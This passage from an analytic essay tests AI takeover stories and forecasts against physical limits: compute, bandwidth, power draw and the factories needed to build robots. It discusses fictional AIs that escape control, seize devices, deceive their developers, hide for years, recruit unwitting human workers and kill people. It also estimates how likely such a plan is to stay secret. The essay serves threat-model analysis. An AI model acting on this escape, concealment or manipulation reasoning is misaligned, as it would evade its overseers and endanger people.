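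Electricity is harder to steal unnoticed. If each device drew 200 watts, a billion of them would draw 200 gigawatts. That is more than three times what Dean expects all AI data centres to need at the end of 2027, and about 5% of the world's average electricity demand in 2030. Homes and offices already have the wiring, so nobody would have to build a data centre, but grid operators would notice such a sudden rise. The story calls the cost of electricity irrelevant. An AI that doesn't pay the bill could ignore the cost, but power stations would still have to supply the extra power.

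*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is more careful about moving data. The AI's file is 50 terabytes, which would take about 11 hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection, roughly the night and morning available in the story. Sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take 46 days. To avoid this delay, the AI sends most devices much smaller, specialised versions of itself, but it still needs several hours to combine what they have learned.

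The story's figure for total computing power is also roughly right. The original run used 4,096 chips for a day, equal to about 33,000 ordinary devices. Half a billion devices running for a week would do about 107,000 times as much work, close to the 100,000-fold increase that Gwern gives. But the AI doesn't seize the devices until the third day, so the increase would be closer to 76,000-fold.

The story skips other delays less noticeably. The day after the larger version finishes training, it is already manufacturing hardware designed for its own needs, and swarms of tiny machines then appear. The story doesn't describe the factories that made the hardware or the machines.

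The original AI also takes very little computation to train. The researcher keeps the run below a legal reporting limit of 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, which about 50,000 H100s could do in a day. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations, over 200,000 times as many. One reader thought this part of the story was unrealistic, arguing that human-level AI would need about as much computation as the story allows and a superintelligence far more. Another asked why, if so little computing power was enough, slightly weaker systems hadn't already taken over the world.

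The takeover doesn't require such a short timetable. Early in the story, the AI calculates that if nobody has noticed its escape, hiding for years or even decades would improve its chance of success. It acts quickly because it can't be sure nobody has noticed, and the narrator calls this the biggest mistake it would ever make. Gwern wrote the story to illustrate a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, so the one-week schedule is part of the premise.

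### People as the workforce

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story that avoids the wait for robots by having human workers make an AI's products. The Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus, which redesigns itself repeatedly during its first day and starts earning money online. The team uses the profits to set up other companies, whose employees turn the AI's designs into products without knowing where the designs came from.

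The Omega Team knows what it is doing and, in the main version of the story, keeps control of the AI, so the story is about a few people gaining power through AI. However, an AI that had deceived or replaced the team could use the same companies to gain power itself.

This shortcut removes less of the build-up than the other four. The engineers already have hands, tools and suppliers, so production can start long before anyone has perfected a humanoid robot. But they still have to build factories and wait for machinery, however good the AI's designs are.

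Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, use human labour differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and gets people to work for it, many without realising it. Sable can't run the world's industry by itself at first, so it has a reason to keep civilisation going until machines can replace human workers.

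Sable needs human labour while robots are scarce, but the plot would still work with a slow transition. Sable could wait ten years or more for robots if it stayed hidden or people couldn't stop it. This arrangement is more believable than Skynet's war, which destroys the industry Skynet depends on.

### Shortening a forecast

*AI 2027* is a forecast with a much more detailed timetable, but people can easily shorten it when they retell it. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and the AI doesn't kill almost everyone until mid-2030. A headline saying that AI will take over in 2027 would seem to match the title but would leave out the years in between.

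Leaving out those two and a half years omits the whole industrial build-up. It also leads readers to judge the scenario too early. If superintelligence arrived in December 2027, as forecast, but no robot factories followed, the scenario would still have been wrong about industry.

A short retelling can also leave out the later median estimates, the admission that the speed of factory conversion is a guess, and the second ending, in which people stay in control. Someone who sees only the race ending could easily mistake one possible schedule for a firm prediction.

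### Technical powers that essays assume

Essays about AI risk can take shortcuts too, even though they are supposed to argue for their conclusions. One critic concluded that essays by Cotra, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky attribute remarkable technical powers to AI without explaining how it would get them.

The critic first disputes the assumption that more researchers, or cleverer ones, would greatly speed up science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than 100-fold in about 70 years, with no obvious acceleration in scientific progress. A lack of better instruments, new data and new concepts may limit research more than a lack of researchers does.

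Papers are a poor measure of progress, as the critic partly concedes. A reader replied that AI would also speed up the work around research, such as gathering evidence and building tools. Another pointed out that many industries steadily improve in cost or performance as people put more effort into them.

The critic also objects to comparisons with AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in about a day. Gwern's researcher uses this example to explain why a powerful AI might need only a short training run. But the day of training came at the end of a much longer development project. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can learn it by playing millions of games against itself. It can't use self-play to discover how an unfamiliar material behaves.

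The critic uses past engineering projects to estimate how long machinery takes to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic expects an AI to need years to design and build a nanofactory, and longer if it had to hide the work. The critic argues that workers hired online couldn't do it in a few months, however good their instructions were.

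These military projects are weak evidence of how fast development could physically go, because they stop for budget disputes, changed requirements and safety reviews, much of which an AI might avoid. But they do suggest that an author who wants to replace fifteen years with a few months should say which steps have become shorter.

Defenders of the essays reply that great intelligence could replace much of the trial and error. One compares an AI to a speedrunner, someone who finishes video games as quickly as possible. Speedrunners are much faster than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs, because they know exactly what to do. Another reader suggests that better simulations could replace some experiments, since scientists already know the physical laws that govern many systems of atoms and mainly struggle to calculate the results.

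Speedrunners are fast because they have practised the same game many times. The first people to build a new kind of machine have no earlier attempts to learn from, so speedrunning is a better comparison for converting a car factory than for inventing nanotechnology. The argument for simulation is stronger, although somebody would still have to build the machine and find out where the simulation was wrong.

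The two sides disagree less about timing than their language suggests. The defender who made the speedrunning comparison expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that the critic might say three to ten years. These ranges overlap between three and five years. Most of the disagreement is about whether the step could happen much faster than that.

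A more general reply is that a story describes only one path. Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as an illustration of how a superintelligence could win, not as a prediction. Showing that one invention would take too long doesn't rule out other paths. The same defender imagines a long list of advanced technologies and argues that an AI needs only one it can develop with very few experiments.

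How much it helps to have several possible technologies depends on whether they face the same obstacle. If ten technologies each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If all ten needed the same kind of new factory, and there was a 10% chance of building it in time, the chance would be at most 10%. A critic therefore has to show that all the alternatives face similar delays, since a defender needs to show only that one of them doesn't.

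The other main reply is that a slower build-up isn't necessarily safer. Colossus can wait years for its complex on Crete, and Sable can let people keep working. The AI in Gwern's story thinks waiting would improve its chances, as long as nobody has noticed it. If people don't know what an AI wants, they may spend the extra years building the robots it needs.

Waiting also gives people more chances to discover the plan. If they had a 2% chance of discovering it each year, the plan would have an 82% chance of staying secret for ten years. At 10% a year, that chance would fall to 35%. Discovery would help only if people could still shut the AI down, which would be harder if they had already given it control of their factories and power stations.
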